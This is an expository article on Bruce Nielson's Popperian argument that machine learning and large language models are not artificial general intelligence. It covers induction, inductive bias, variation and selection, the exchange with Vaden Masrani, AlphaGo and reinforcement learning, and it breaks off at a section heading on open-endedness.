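# Bruce Nielson's argument that machine learning and large language models are not artificial general intelligence

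## Bruce Nielson and the theory of knowledge behind the argument

Bruce Nielson co-hosts the podcast *The Theory of Anything* and argues that machine learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, is not artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nielson uses AGI to mean a program that can create an explanation of anything that has one, as people can. His argument rests on a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) began and David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, extended. Nielson worked out much of his argument in 2020 and 2021, before large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached the public.

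Nielson and Johansen say their podcast, *The Theory of Anything*, especially emphasizes the search for AGI through Popper's theory of knowledge. Their framework comes from Deutsch, who holds that four theories (quantum mechanics, Darwinian evolution, Popper's theory of knowledge and the theory of computation) form an early "theory of everything". According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Critical Rationalism & Religion with Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen*, the notes to an interview with both hosts, Nielson is a lifelong Latter-day Saint and former Mormon blogger who went back to university to pursue the problem of AGI, studying for a master's in machine learning at Georgia Tech. As a blogger, he was sympathetic to Deutsch but had doubts. He ends *David Deutsch's Four Strands*, a post on The Millennial Star, by saying that Deutsch does not yet have enough observational evidence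 for the larger claims.

Nielson took the degree after reading Deutsch's essay "Creative Blocks", which the podcast's notes to episode 58 say inspired him to go back and study AI (reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of The Theory of Anything*). The essay appeared in the online magazine Aeon in 2012, the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried an abridged text, and Nielson went back over it on the podcast in 2023. Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible, that six decades of work had made no progress towards it, and that the obstacle is philosophical, because without Popper's theory of knowledge nobody can begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, immediately objected to "no progress", citing probabilistic graphical models and some neural networks as real advances. A master's in machine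 learning is an odd response to an essay that places the problem outside computer science, but the degree may explain why Nielson argues so much more than Deutsch does about what particular algorithms do.

### Conjecture and refutation

Francis Bacon popularised the view that scientists collect observations and generalise from them to laws. For example, they see a thousand white swans and infer that all swans are white. David Hume pointed out that this inference is invalid however many swans they see, which seemed to leave science without a foundation. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021), which Nielson wrote with Daniel Elton, says that Popper solved this problem by dropping the demand that theories be justified, or even shown to be probable. On Popper's account, scientists start with a problem, guess at solutions, try to refute the guesses, and keep those that survive.

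The paper's example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, shifts slightly with each orbit. The problem was that Newton's theory left about 43 seconds of arc per century of this shift unexplained, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets. One guess kept Newton's theory and added an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but astronomers looked for it and found nothing. Einstein's guess, the general theory of relativity of 1915, replaced Newton's force with the curvature of space and time, and its equations accounted for the missing 43 seconds. The two theories also gave different predictions for the bending of starlight, which nobody had yet measured. Light grazing the sun should bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc according to Einstein's theory, and by half that according to Newton's. Arthur Eddington's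 eclipse expedition of 1919 measured the positions of stars near the sun, and the results favoured Einstein.

Nielson and Elton conclude that accumulating observations is unnecessary, since a single one can start the process if it conflicts with current theory. This oversimplifies the history, because astronomers needed decades of careful timings to establish such a small discrepancy. But no number of timings contained the idea of curved space-time, which somebody had to think of. The observations gave scientists a problem to solve and later a way to test the solution.

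Many philosophers dispute the claim that evidence never makes a theory more probable. A review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today calls that denial "deeply problematic" and recommends Bayesian accounts, on which evidence raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis. This disagreement has limited bearing on the argument about machines, because a Bayesian who thinks that the eclipse made relativity more probable still needs relativity on the list of hypotheses before the eclipse. The exception is a scheme such as Solomonoff induction, which starts with every computable hypothesis on the list, but no computer can carry out such a scheme.

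### What Deutsch adds to Popper

A hypothesis can be testable without being worth testing. A *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the example that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. This isn't worth testing because it doesn't explain why the dose is one kilogram rather than two. Deutsch's criterion is that a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail would stop it from accounting for them. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall made Newton's theory fit Mercury's orbit by changing the 2 in the inverse-square law to 2.00000016. He chose that figure because it gave the right answer for Mercury, and he could have chosen another to fit a different planet. Einstein's theory, by contrast, has no comparable number to adjust.

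Nielson accepts the criterion only in part. The notes to episode 81 (March 2024) describe a sympathetic critique of it, including the question of whether our best theories really are hard to vary and a possible link to Popper's earlier objection to ad hoc rescues. In the next episode, Nielson offers his own formulation, "Popper's ratchet", under which a scientist may repair a theory only in ways that make it more testable. Proposing Vulcan was legitimate under this rule because it gave astronomers a specific place to look, but declaring the planet invisible after the search had failed would not have been.

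Some explanations also have reach, Deutsch's word for the power to solve problems beyond those they were created to solve. Einstein developed general relativity to solve a problem about gravity, and engineers now use it to correct the clocks on navigation satellites, though nobody had to collect satellite data first. An explanation describes what is going on, so it applies wherever the same thing happens, including places from which we have no observations.

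Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle understand and create any explanation. *Creative Blocks* argues that the ability to create new explanations makes something a person, and would make an AGI a person too. Deutsch argues that apes lack this ability and can copy useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* cites the book's claim that a true AI would be a universal explainer. On this view generality is a threshold, not a scale, so a program could improve at many tasks without getting any nearer to it. The claim that people are universal explainers is hard to test, because a person's failure to understand something so far does not refute it. Nielson devoted a June 2024 episode to whether it is falsifiable.

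### Why Nielson thinks AGI is possible

Nielson does not object to the idea of a thinking machine, for a reason that comes from the theory of computation, which Nielson explains for beginners in The Millennial Star's *An Introduction to the Theory of Computation*. Some machines can run more kinds of program than others. A coin-operated turnstile has very limited logic, and a similar machine with a simple memory can do more. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited paper tape, one cell at a time, and no machine seems able to run more kinds of program than this one. Theorists gave it several tapes, or replaced the tape with a two-dimensional sheet, and each time they proved that the new machine could run nothing the old one could not. The Church-Turing thesis is the conjecture that no more powerful kind of computer exists.

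The next step extends the thesis from mathematics to physics. As Deutsch states it in "Creative Blocks", some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in as much detail as desired, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do, given enough time and memory. Since a brain is a physical object, some program would do what a brain does, including creating explanations. According to the notes for episode 11 of the podcast (27 December 2020), as listed on My Podcast Data, the hosts "now prove" in this way that AGI is possible.

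"Prove" is stronger than what Nielson says elsewhere. The undated Millennial Star post *The Turing Principle* treats the principle as a scientific conjecture that has survived every test so far and that a better theory could replace. Deutsch says that quantum theory allowed a proof in the 1980s, but a stronger version of the principle also requires the simulation to be efficient. Nobody has deduced that version from the laws of physics, as *Quantized* points out, partly because physicists do not yet have a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. The mathematician Roger Penrose rejects the conclusion and thinks that the brain does something no Turing machine can do. Nielson wanted to agree with Penrose, and wrote under the introductory post that "my heart is all Penrose and my brain is all Deutsch".

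Another objection accepts the physics but treats the mind as a program only in a metaphorical sense. The philosopher John Searle compares the idea to older descriptions of the mind as a steam engine or a telegraph, which also drew on the technology of the day. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics, and that nobody ever showed that a steam engine could imitate every other physical object. His reply shows that the right program exists, but not how to find it. An ordinary laptop is already a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it explains nothing because it lacks that program. Nielson's argument is therefore about today's methods of making programs, not about machines as such.

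### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies them by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers, until an answer comes out, such as the probability that the photograph shows a certain person. The weights start out random and the answers worthless. In Nielson and Elton's outline, training then runs in two loops. In the inner loop the program scores how wrong the answers are (the score is the loss), works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little way in the better direction:

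new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It repeats this until the loss stops falling, a procedure called gradient descent. In the outer loop, someone changes the settings that the inner loop doesn't change, such as the step size, and runs the inner loop again.

A language model learns in the same way from text. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the one that did come next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Once the model has been trained on a vast amount of text, developers train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at these problems, and training adjusts the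 weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Nielson and Elton remark that nobody knows how to program a really good face recogniser by hand, yet deep learning (training networks with many layers) can produce one. Wolfram writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that the basic structure of a network can be simple, but we still do not really know why trained networks work.

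### AI and AGI

Nielson treats AI and AGI as different subjects. The notes to episode 24 (14 June 2021) say that the popular media confuse the two, and that all the progress is in AI while all the interest is in AGI. They call AI an exciting field "even though it's not a path to AGI". Deutsch had made a similar complaint in 2012. He said that "AI" originally meant what "AGI" means now, but people began using it for game players, search engines and chatbots. They then had to add "general" to recover the original meaning, which left the false impression that an AGI is a cleverer chatbot.

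The episode note states a conclusion without arguing for it, but Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks* gives an argument. It says that human brains have a distinguishing ability that programmers cannot specify in the way they specify everything else a program does. Programmers can describe a correct tax return in advance, but not a new explanation, because whoever described it would already have it. Machine learning poses some difficulty for this argument, since developers specify only the loss, and a solution that nobody foresaw may achieve a low loss. It is less clear whether any loss could pick out a good new explanation.

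The 2021 paper classes both narrow AI and AGI as forms of variation and selection, which means producing candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. Nielson therefore cannot distinguish people from machines by saying that only people learn through trial and error. The difference between narrow AI and AGI has to lie in what each produces.

### The argument in steps

Put together from Deutsch's writings and Nielson's, the argument runs as follows.

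1. Explanatory knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and no procedure derives it from observations. This is Popper's premise, and Deutsch and Nielson share it.
2. People are universal explainers. The premise is Deutsch's. Nielson works with it while asking how anyone could test it.
3. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, brains included, so some possible program is an AGI. Deutsch gave the premise this form, building on Turing, and Nielson defends it.
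4. A program that cannot create new explanations is not an AGI, however well it does other things. This is Deutsch's definition, and Nielson adopts it.
5. Machine learning creates knowledge of a limited kind. This is Nielson's premise, and the two dispute it. Deutsch recognises only biological evolution and human minds as sources of knowledge; Nielson counts some algorithms as well, and accepts that machine learning performs a statistical kind of induction, though not the kind that Popper refuted.
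6. What machine learning creates is, for the most part, predictive rules of thumb without reach, and not explanations. The premise is Nielson's, with Elton.
7. Machine learning is therefore not AGI, and progress in it is not progress towards AGI. Deutsch drew this conclusion about the whole field in 2012, and Nielson about AI in 2021. The first half follows from 4 and 6 if "for the most part" becomes "always". The second half needs something more, namely that further work on the same methods will not yield a program that explains.

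## How machine learning learns, on Nielson's account

Popper held that induction does not exist, but textbooks teach machine learning as a kind of induction, and machine learning works. Nielson and Elton begin their 2021 paper with this apparent conflict and resolve it by separating two meanings of "induction".

They use "Baconian induction" to mean the supposed logical inference from observed swans to all swans, which Hume attacked, and they say it does not exist. Statistical induction, which does exist, produces a useful rule of thumb rather than a law of nature. A statistician takes a random sample of swans, counts the white ones and predicts how common white swans are among the rest.

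Suppose someone in sixteenth-century Europe samples swans at random and without error. Every swan in the sample is white, so a statistical model based on it predicts that 100% of swans are white. The prediction works on any lake in Europe but fails in Australia, where black swans live. A bigger sample would not help, because the extra swans would also be European. The sampler would need to suspect beforehand that location matters, and nothing in the sample indicates this. Nielson and Elton conclude that statistical models have no reach beyond the domain sampled.

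They go too far when they add that such models make no new claims and so never risk refutation. "The next swan on the Danube will be white" is a claim about a swan outside the sample, and a black one would refute it. The example does show that a statistical model contains nothing to indicate where its predictions will stop working, whereas an explanation of why European swans are white might indicate this.

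### Why data are not enough

Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, makes an argument he calls the futility of bias-free learning. In the notes to episode 91 of their podcast (August 2024), Nielson and Johansen describe it as the same argument Popper made against induction.

For example, a forager might describe mushrooms by three yes/no features, namely whether the cap is red, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the mushroom grows on wood. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of mushroom. A rule labels every kind either edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the forager learns the correct labels of five kinds, each label rules out half of the remaining rules, which leaves 8. Those 8 rules cover every possible way of labelling the other three kinds. For any untested kind, four of the rules label it edible and four label it poisonous, so the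 five known labels don't help the forager classify it.

The forager can solve this by assuming something in advance, for instance that a single feature determines whether a mushroom is poisonous. Only six rules meet that condition (only red caps are poisonous, only red caps are edible, and so on for the other features). Any two of the six agree on at most four kinds of mushroom, so at most one rule can fit all five examples, and the forager can use it to label the remaining kinds. The forager eats safely if the assumption is true, but if it is false, a wrong rule may still fit all five examples.

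Mitchell calls such an assumption an inductive bias. Predictions about unseen cases follow by ordinary deduction from the data and the bias together, but not from the data alone. Popper likewise held that observations cannot produce a general theory, so somebody has to guess one first. Nielson concludes that the two men differ only in how they use the word "induction", which Mitchell applies to this kind of learning and Popper reserved for the idea he refuted.

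Popper's own writing supports this. Vaden Masrani, one of the few followers of Popper who work in machine learning, wrote a critique of the 2021 paper, *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, which includes Nielson's reply. In it he quotes a passage from *Realism and the Aim of Science* in which Popper imagines a pipe that drops a ball every second. Some balls are steel, and they come in various colours. The designer of this world has given it laws, such as that steel balls always come in threes, or that 40 out of every hundred steel balls are yellow. A machine with a magnetic needle, a colour detector and some counters could discover these regularities. Popper accepted that it would learn from experience, and called it an inductive machine. But it works only because its makers have adjusted it to the kind of law that holds in that world, and nobody can find out by induction whether a world is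 of the right kind. This adjustment plays the same role as Mitchell's bias.

Still, "the same argument" overstates the agreement. Thornton (2011), in *Is there any Need to Mention Induction?*, compares Hume's problem with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Both seem to rule out a method of induction that works regardless of context. According to Thornton, machine learning researchers accept that conclusion, whereas Popper proposes a general mechanism. If a forager who follows Popper gets ill, he will criticise the idea that one feature is decisive and think of another idea, whereas Mitchell's learner keeps its bias until a person changes it. So Mitchell and Popper agree about what learning has to start from, but Mitchell's argument doesn't include the criticism of starting points, which is half of Popper's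 theory.

In *Machine Guessing*, the Warwick philosopher David Miller, another of Popper's defenders, accepts that a learning procedure is itself a guess about what will suit the task. Contrary to Nielson, he concludes that learning machines may be impressive engineering but are "devoid of methodological significance". Miller also points out that a learner has to sort events into types before it can generalise, and an event does not itself specify what would count as a repetition of it. In the mushroom example, a person had already chosen caps, rings and wood as the features to consider. This objection has less force against deep learning, because nobody gives a face recogniser a list of features, and it finds them in the pixels during training. The network still has a bias, but it lies in the network's design and training method and is much harder to state.

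### Learning as variation and selection

If people supply the bias and the data only rule things out, it is not obvious what training contributes. Nielson and Elton answer with a theory from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who extended Popper's account of science to every increase in knowledge. Their version has five steps:

1. Start with a problem.
2. Propose one or more solutions.
3. Measure how well they solve it.
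4. Over time, keep the better ones.
5. Return to step 2 until the problem is solved well enough or the search reaches an optimum.

This is much broader than biological evolution, because the variants don't have to be random or inherit anything from earlier ones. Campbell's example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that tries one direction after another when it meets an obstacle and keeps to the first open one. The words "over time" in step 4 allow for methods that sometimes accept a worse solution temporarily to escape a dead end. In a leading AI textbook, Nielson and Elton find the same pattern in route-finding, in game programs that search through possible moves, and in much else.

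Nielson and Elton read the two training loops of deep learning as two searches by variation and selection, one inside the other. The variants are sets of weights in the inner loop and choices of settings in the outer one. Campbell had described this kind of nesting, which also occurs in biology. Natural selection produced the immune system, which runs its own search for antibodies that fit an invader. Nielson and Elton also cite a finding that large networks with random weights already contain smaller networks that perform well. So someone can get a good network by choosing which connections to keep, without changing any weight. This is literally selection, but it doesn't show that ordinary training works the same way.

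The outer loop fits the scheme well, since people try several settings and keep the best. The inner loop fits less easily, because gradient descent calculates a direction from the slope and moves, rather than trying several directions and rejecting the bad ones as the paramecium does. In the notes to episode 26 (12 July 2021), which My Podcast Data reproduces, Nielson asks whether gradient descent needs variation and selection, whether it is "really and truly inductive", or whether it creates no knowledge at all despite its obvious improvements. He gives no answer there, but promises that machine learning will turn out to raise exciting problems for the theory of knowledge.

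### Linear regression as a counterexample

Campbell predicted that every gain in knowledge would prove to involve variation and selection. Nielson and Elton looked for an exception, and their best candidate is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

Take the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model y = wx, where w is the one number to learn. A formula called the normal equation gives the best w directly. Multiply each x by its y and add up the results, then divide by the sum of the squared x's:

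w = (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 28 / 14 = 2

Gradient descent gets there by stages. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope at any w is 14w − 28. With a step size of 0.05 the rule is:

new w = w − 0.05 × (14w − 28)

Starting from 0, this gives 1.4, then 1.82, then 1.946, and each step removes 70% of the remaining distance to 2. With a step size of 0.15, the sequence runs 0, 4.2, −0.42 and moves further from 2 every time, so somebody would have to try another setting, which is an example of the outer loop.

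Both methods lead to the same line. If finding it by successive guesses counts as a gain in knowledge, then finding it by a single calculation, with no guesses, should count too. Nielson and Elton infer that Campbell "may be incorrect" that variation and selection are the only source of knowledge. They explain that people still use gradient descent for regression because the normal equation soon takes too much computation as problems grow. On this view, trial and error is often valuable because it makes a problem tractable, though the knowledge could in principle have been gained another way.

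Nielson and Elton's own remarks suggest a possible defence of Campbell. People had to discover the normal equation and decide that a straight line was worth fitting. Nielson and Elton make a similar point about Bayesian methods. A Bayesian program updates its probabilities by a fixed formula, but a person must choose the prior (the probabilities it starts with), and a prior that is too narrow may leave out the truth. People find good priors by trial and error, so Nielson and Elton insist that successful Bayesian updating is always part of a larger process of variation and selection. If that brings Bayesian updating under Campbell's theory, it brings regression under it too. The regression example would then show only that some stages of learning involve no variation and selection, which would not refute Campbell.

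### Masrani's objections

Masrani thinks there was never a real puzzle about Popper and machine learning. Hume showed that observations do not entail a general law, meaning that the observations could all be true and the law false. Nielson and Elton write that we are never justified in "reasoning" to a universal statement, which treats entailment as the only kind of reasoning. The argument that Susan will be late today because she has been late before is sensible, though it is not a proof. Popper's work rules out proofs from past observations but not sensible arguments from them, so machine learning does not need to be reconciled with it.

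Masrani is right about the wording, but this does little to weaken Nielson's argument. In his 2023 reply, Nielson says that he had always regarded the conflict as purely linguistic, and that it was the least interesting part of the paper.

A more damaging complaint is that the five-step scheme excludes nothing. Besides regression, Nielson and Elton offer naive Bayes as an exception. A naive Bayes spam filter takes the overall frequency of spam, multiplies it by how often each word in the message appears in spam, and does the same calculation for ordinary mail. Nielson and Elton saw only a fixed formula here, but Masrani points out that they left out the last stage, in which the filter compares the two scores and picks the higher. With that stage included, naive Bayes follows all five steps, because "spam" and "not spam" are the candidate solutions, the scores measure them, and the filter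 keeps the one that scores higher.

Nielson concedes in the reply that naive Bayes was a bad example and relies on regression instead. Regression is a better example because the normal equation produces one answer and never tests it. Gradient descent also has only one candidate at a time, but it measures that candidate and repeats the process, so "selection" in the inner loop means much less than choosing among rivals. Nielson has since made a similar complaint about Kieren, a defender of induction. In the notes to episode 128, he and Johansen report his charge that Kieren had removed so much meaning from the word "induction" that nothing could count against it.

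Masrani also objects to the paper's definition of knowledge. Nielson and Elton define "knowledge-creation" as the improvement of variants. Any algorithm that improves variants therefore creates knowledge by definition, and we learn nothing about algorithms from the claim. The definition also undermines the paper's own counterexample. The normal equation improves no variants, so under this definition it creates no knowledge and cannot be a case of knowledge arising some other way.

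Regression is a problem for Campbell again if it is judged by fit, which is his own standard. He was trying to account for all increases in the "fit of system to environment", as the notes to episode 114 put it, and Nielson's reply uses another of Campbell's phrases, "inductive achievement". Anyone can measure how well a line fits three points without knowing how it was found. But fit is a modest standard, and meeting it does not settle whether an algorithm creates knowledge in Deutsch's sense.

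Nielson's main defence in 2023 is that Masrani mistook the paper's purpose. He says he set out Campbell's theory in its strongest form to test it, and found it wrong. The discussion of regression does read that way, apart from the "may be". In the conclusion, however, Nielson and Elton say that universal Darwinism, another name for Campbell's theory, provides "a stronger and more general foundation" for understanding intelligent algorithms than induction does, and they make the same recommendation in the abstract. The two positions are compatible, since variation and selection could account for most learning without accounting for all of it. But recommending a theory is very different from testing it and finding it wrong, so Masrani had good reason to take the paper as an endorsement.

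The conclusion also plays down the exceptions because they perform worse. Elsewhere in the paper, Nielson and Elton report that naive Bayes gets nearly 20% of a standard set of handwritten digits wrong, against 0.21% for a deep network. That gap is a good reason to use deep networks, but it doesn't support Campbell's claim that there is no other source of knowledge. Even a poor classifier would contradict that claim if it learned anything by other means. Elton conceded more than Nielson did. He agreed entirely with Masrani's criticisms, admitted that he and Nielson had rushed the paper, and called the framework too "meta" so far to produce anything interesting.

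Most of this matters more for Campbell's views than for AGI. Nielson's argument about machines does not need a universal theory of knowledge. It needs the claim that machine learning finds regularities with the help of a suitable bias, which Mitchell's argument supports, and the claim that it finds only regularities.

### From prediction to explanation

Nielson and Elton say only that machine learning seldom produces explanations. Developers train a model to predict, but it does not follow that prediction is all it can do.

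*A new way to explain LLM-based AI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observes that any well-posed problem amounts to predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. For example, if a program has to continue the text "48,317 × 2,906 =" and that product appeared nowhere in its training text, the only reliable way to predict the digits is to multiply. "Predict the next token" describes the program's task, not the method it uses internally. The task therefore doesn't rule out the right method, though this alone doesn't show that training will find it.

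Accurate prediction also does not show that a model has found an explanation. Hall's adjusted exponent gave the right figure for Mercury, so his formula and Einstein's theory would have scored equally well on a loss that covered only predictions about Mercury. Einstein's theory would have scored better on a loss that also covered the other planets and the bending of starlight. Training on a wider range of cases can therefore push a model towards something more like an explanation, but, as with the swans, it puts no pressure on the model to predict correctly in cases unlike any in the data.

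Nielson's own framework contains a stronger reason for doubt. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, not good explanations. Yet on the view Nielson takes from Deutsch, it produced people, who can explain anything. So variation and selection can produce an explainer while selecting for something else. Nielson classes deep learning as variation and selection, so he cannot rule out the same outcome there merely because training selects for low loss. He could fairly reply that evolution took billions of years and, as far as anyone knows, produced such an explainer only once. That bears on how likely the outcome is, but he would still be conceding that it is possible.

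*Knowledge Creation and Induction* (2021), a listener's blog post responding to episode 26 of the podcast, takes a position similar to Nielson's. It accepts that machine learning creates knowledge but no explanations, and that any theory involved comes from the programmer. But it doesn't rule out that some arrangement of artificial neurons could create theories. It adds that a programmer would have to supply the theory behind any AGI, so the programmer's role cannot count against neural networks in particular. Nielson's case therefore depends on what trained models turn out to produce, which a description of how developers train them cannot settle.

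## What Nielson thinks machine learning lacks

Deutsch thinks machine learning lacks knowledge itself. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he claims that no evolutionary algorithm, a program that works by variation and selection, has yet created any. Nielson calls this position the two-sources hypothesis, because it recognises only biological evolution and human minds as sources of knowledge. Popper and Campbell argued that programs that create knowledge by variation and selection are common and easy to write. Nielson compared the two positions in a June 2021 episode, whose notes My Podcast Data reproduces, and returned to the subject in episodes 75 to 80, in early 2024.

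### The walking robot

Deutsch's example is a robot that learns to walk. A researcher writes a set of simple commands, and a computer combines them at random into programs. It tries each program on the robot, keeps the ones that move it furthest, changes them slightly and tries again. Eventually the robot walks, using a program nobody wrote. Deutsch doubts that the algorithm created the knowledge of how to walk. The researcher chose the commands and the measure of success, and probably adjusted them whenever the robot made no progress, so the knowledge may have come from the researcher.

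Real projects give this doubt some support. Wiley used a genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks that control a four-legged walker. The algorithm could not even get the walker to stand with a single large network, but it made progress once Wiley changed the network's architecture. The algorithm still had to find out how to move the legs, though, because the new architecture did not specify that.

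Nielson's objection relies on Deutsch's own criterion, that knowledge is adapted information that causes itself to remain so. "Adapted" means fit for some purpose, and the rest means that the information persists because of what it does. A gene for sharper eyesight persists because animals that see better leave more offspring, and engineers keep using a theory because it solves their problems. This differs greatly from the traditional idea of knowledge. Molnar (2021), in *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, a thesis that restates Deutsch's view, says that knowledge in this sense is neither justified nor true. The robot's program seems to meet the criterion, because it is fit for walking and survives repeated rounds of selection by making the robot walk.

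Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto have another version of the criterion in constructor theory, which restates physics in terms of possible and impossible transformations. Nielson spends episode 76 asking whether this version excludes the robot. In episode 80 he puts the robot and other doubtful cases into a separate category, "simul-knowledge", short for a simulacrum of knowledge ("simulacrum" is Deutsch's word). Nielson and Johansen say a theory of simul-knowledge is easy to produce, because it is just the constructor theory of knowledge "without any implicit additional criteria". If so, the theory as written covers the robot, and Deutsch must be excluding it for a reason the theory doesn't state.

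### Antibodies, animals and the missing criterion

Nielson also cites the immune system. During an infection, some cells rapidly mutate the genes for their antibodies, and the body multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader. Some of these cells survive for years. The information in them is adapted and persists because it works, yet the person did not inherit it and nobody thought of it. Deutsch could reply that this is biological evolution on a small scale. But if his first source includes a few weeks of selection among the cells of one body, it is hard to see why it should exclude selection among programs in a computer.

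Deutsch says that animals create no knowledge because all their knowledge is in their genes. A rat that has learned its way round a maze is a problem for this view, since none of its ancestors saw that maze. Deutsch can reply that the genes supplied the rat's ability to learn, much as the researcher supplied the robot's commands. Nielson points out in episode 78 that Deutsch also accepts that some animals have memes, which are behaviours that one animal copies from another. This conflicts with Deutsch's view because memes are by definition knowledge outside the genome.

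Crediting a rat's knowledge to its genes or a robot's to its programmer could also lead to denying knowledge to people, because human genes built the human brain. Deutsch avoids this by holding that people are universal explainers, so their genes don't limit what they can come to know. He can therefore deny knowledge to rats and robots only if there is a sharp threshold between them and people.

Nielson's list also includes trade secrets, which is surprising because people think them up. A secret recipe might belong on the list if a firm keeps using it because the product sells, without anyone knowing why the recipe works.

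The unstated criterion has to be something that evolution and human thought share and the robot lacks. It can't be explanation, because biological evolution explains nothing and Deutsch still counts it as a source. One question in episode 77 is whether there is a physical difference, or whether evolution and minds just search more broadly and deeply. A plausible candidate is open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and interesting things without reaching a fixed end. Evolution went on from bacteria to produce whales, but the robot's program will only get better at walking.

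If that is the missing criterion, much of this dispute is about the word "knowledge", and both men can agree that the robot lacks something important. They could still disagree about AI research. Researchers might move toward AGI by making simple algorithms create more knowledge, but only if those algorithms already create some.

### AlphaGo

One could credit the programmer in the robot example, but much less so in the case of AlphaGo. DeepMind's Go program first learned to imitate human games and then played against itself, adjusting its weights to make winning moves more likely. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to Gigaom, the live commentators could not tell at first whether AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was brilliant or a bug. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, and the program went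 on to win the game.

Nielson devoted episode 34 (November 2021) to the match. He says AlphaGo invented a style of play unknown to humans, changed how people play, and surprised even its programmers. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, did nothing comparable. Deep Blue judged positions by a formula that its programmers had written and tuned with help from grandmasters, whereas AlphaGo learned how to judge them. AlphaGo's programmers provided the rules and the method of learning, but could not have provided move 37, because no player knew it was good.

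Nielson concludes that AlphaGo fits Campbell's account and challenges the "Pseudo-Deutsch Theory of Knowledge". This is his name for a view popular among Deutsch's followers, which he distinguishes from what Deutsch has said. But he says that AlphaGo "definitely" lacks the kind of creativity that universal explainers have, because it has no explanatory knowledge or understanding.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a Utrecht University blog post, gives one reason to agree with Nielson. It observes that a later version of AlphaGo, which taught itself in three days, has only implicit knowledge. The program can't communicate what it knows, and people can only get at it by playing against the program. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a human master often can't say why a move feels right either.

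Reach is a better test. A player who understands why a group of stones is safe can use the idea on a smaller board, or work out what would change if the rules changed. AlphaGo's networks took a 19-by-19 board as input, and DeepMind would have had to retrain them for anything else. AlphaGo was creative in the limited sense that it found moves nobody had thought of, but people had chosen the game and the standard of success. A universal explainer can also ask why the moves work, invent another game, or decide that a different problem is more interesting.

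AlphaGo did not explain its new moves, so professionals had to study them and work out what they were for. They then changed their own play. They have not caught up with the programs, but Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two games out of three against KataGo, a current Go program. Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favor, roughly equivalent to one extra move.

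### Explanation and universality

Nielson requires an AGI to produce explanations, and he and Masrani largely agree that machine learning does not. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani describes machine learning as a tool that finds patterns and "doesn't theorize". His example is a hospital that uses the number of visits in previous Decembers to decide how many nurses it needs this December. Everyone knows that this December won't be quite like the others, but the forecast is still useful. However, it includes no explanation of why people come to the hospital. Such an explanation would help the managers predict what will happen if a new virus appears or another hospital closes.

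A case from biology makes the boundary less clear. Flatworms can regrow a head or a tail from a small piece of their bodies, and for years biologists had no model that fitted all the experiments. In 2015 an evolutionary algorithm found one. The model describes a mechanism in which certain genes switch others on and off, so it is much closer to an explanation than the robot's way of walking is. The algorithm's designers had decided in advance that the answer would be a network of genes and given the program a way to simulate the experiments. Someone who credits the programmer can point to this, but the designers did not know which network was right.

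Universality is a further requirement, and the nearest thing to it in Nielson's discussions of machine learning is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The notes to episode 28 call it a "general purpose learner", with important caveats. One version, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After every action it corrects the estimate:

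new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose a robot in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching the last square, and the discount is 0.9. After enough tries, its estimate of the value of stepping forward is 1 from the square next to the goal, 0.9 from the square before that, and 0.81 from the one before that. The value of the goal has spread backwards along the corridor, so the robot can reach the goal by choosing the action with the highest estimate in each square.

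The formula isn't specific to corridors, so the same program can learn many other tasks. If there are too many situations for a table, a neural network can estimate the values instead, which is the subject of episode 43. The notes to that episode leave open whether reinforcement learning is a general-purpose learner and whether it is a path to AGI. Its generality is limited, though, because someone has to define the situations, actions and rewards before learning can start, and finding out what the problem is can be most of a scientist's work.

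### Open-endedness and the trouble with objectives

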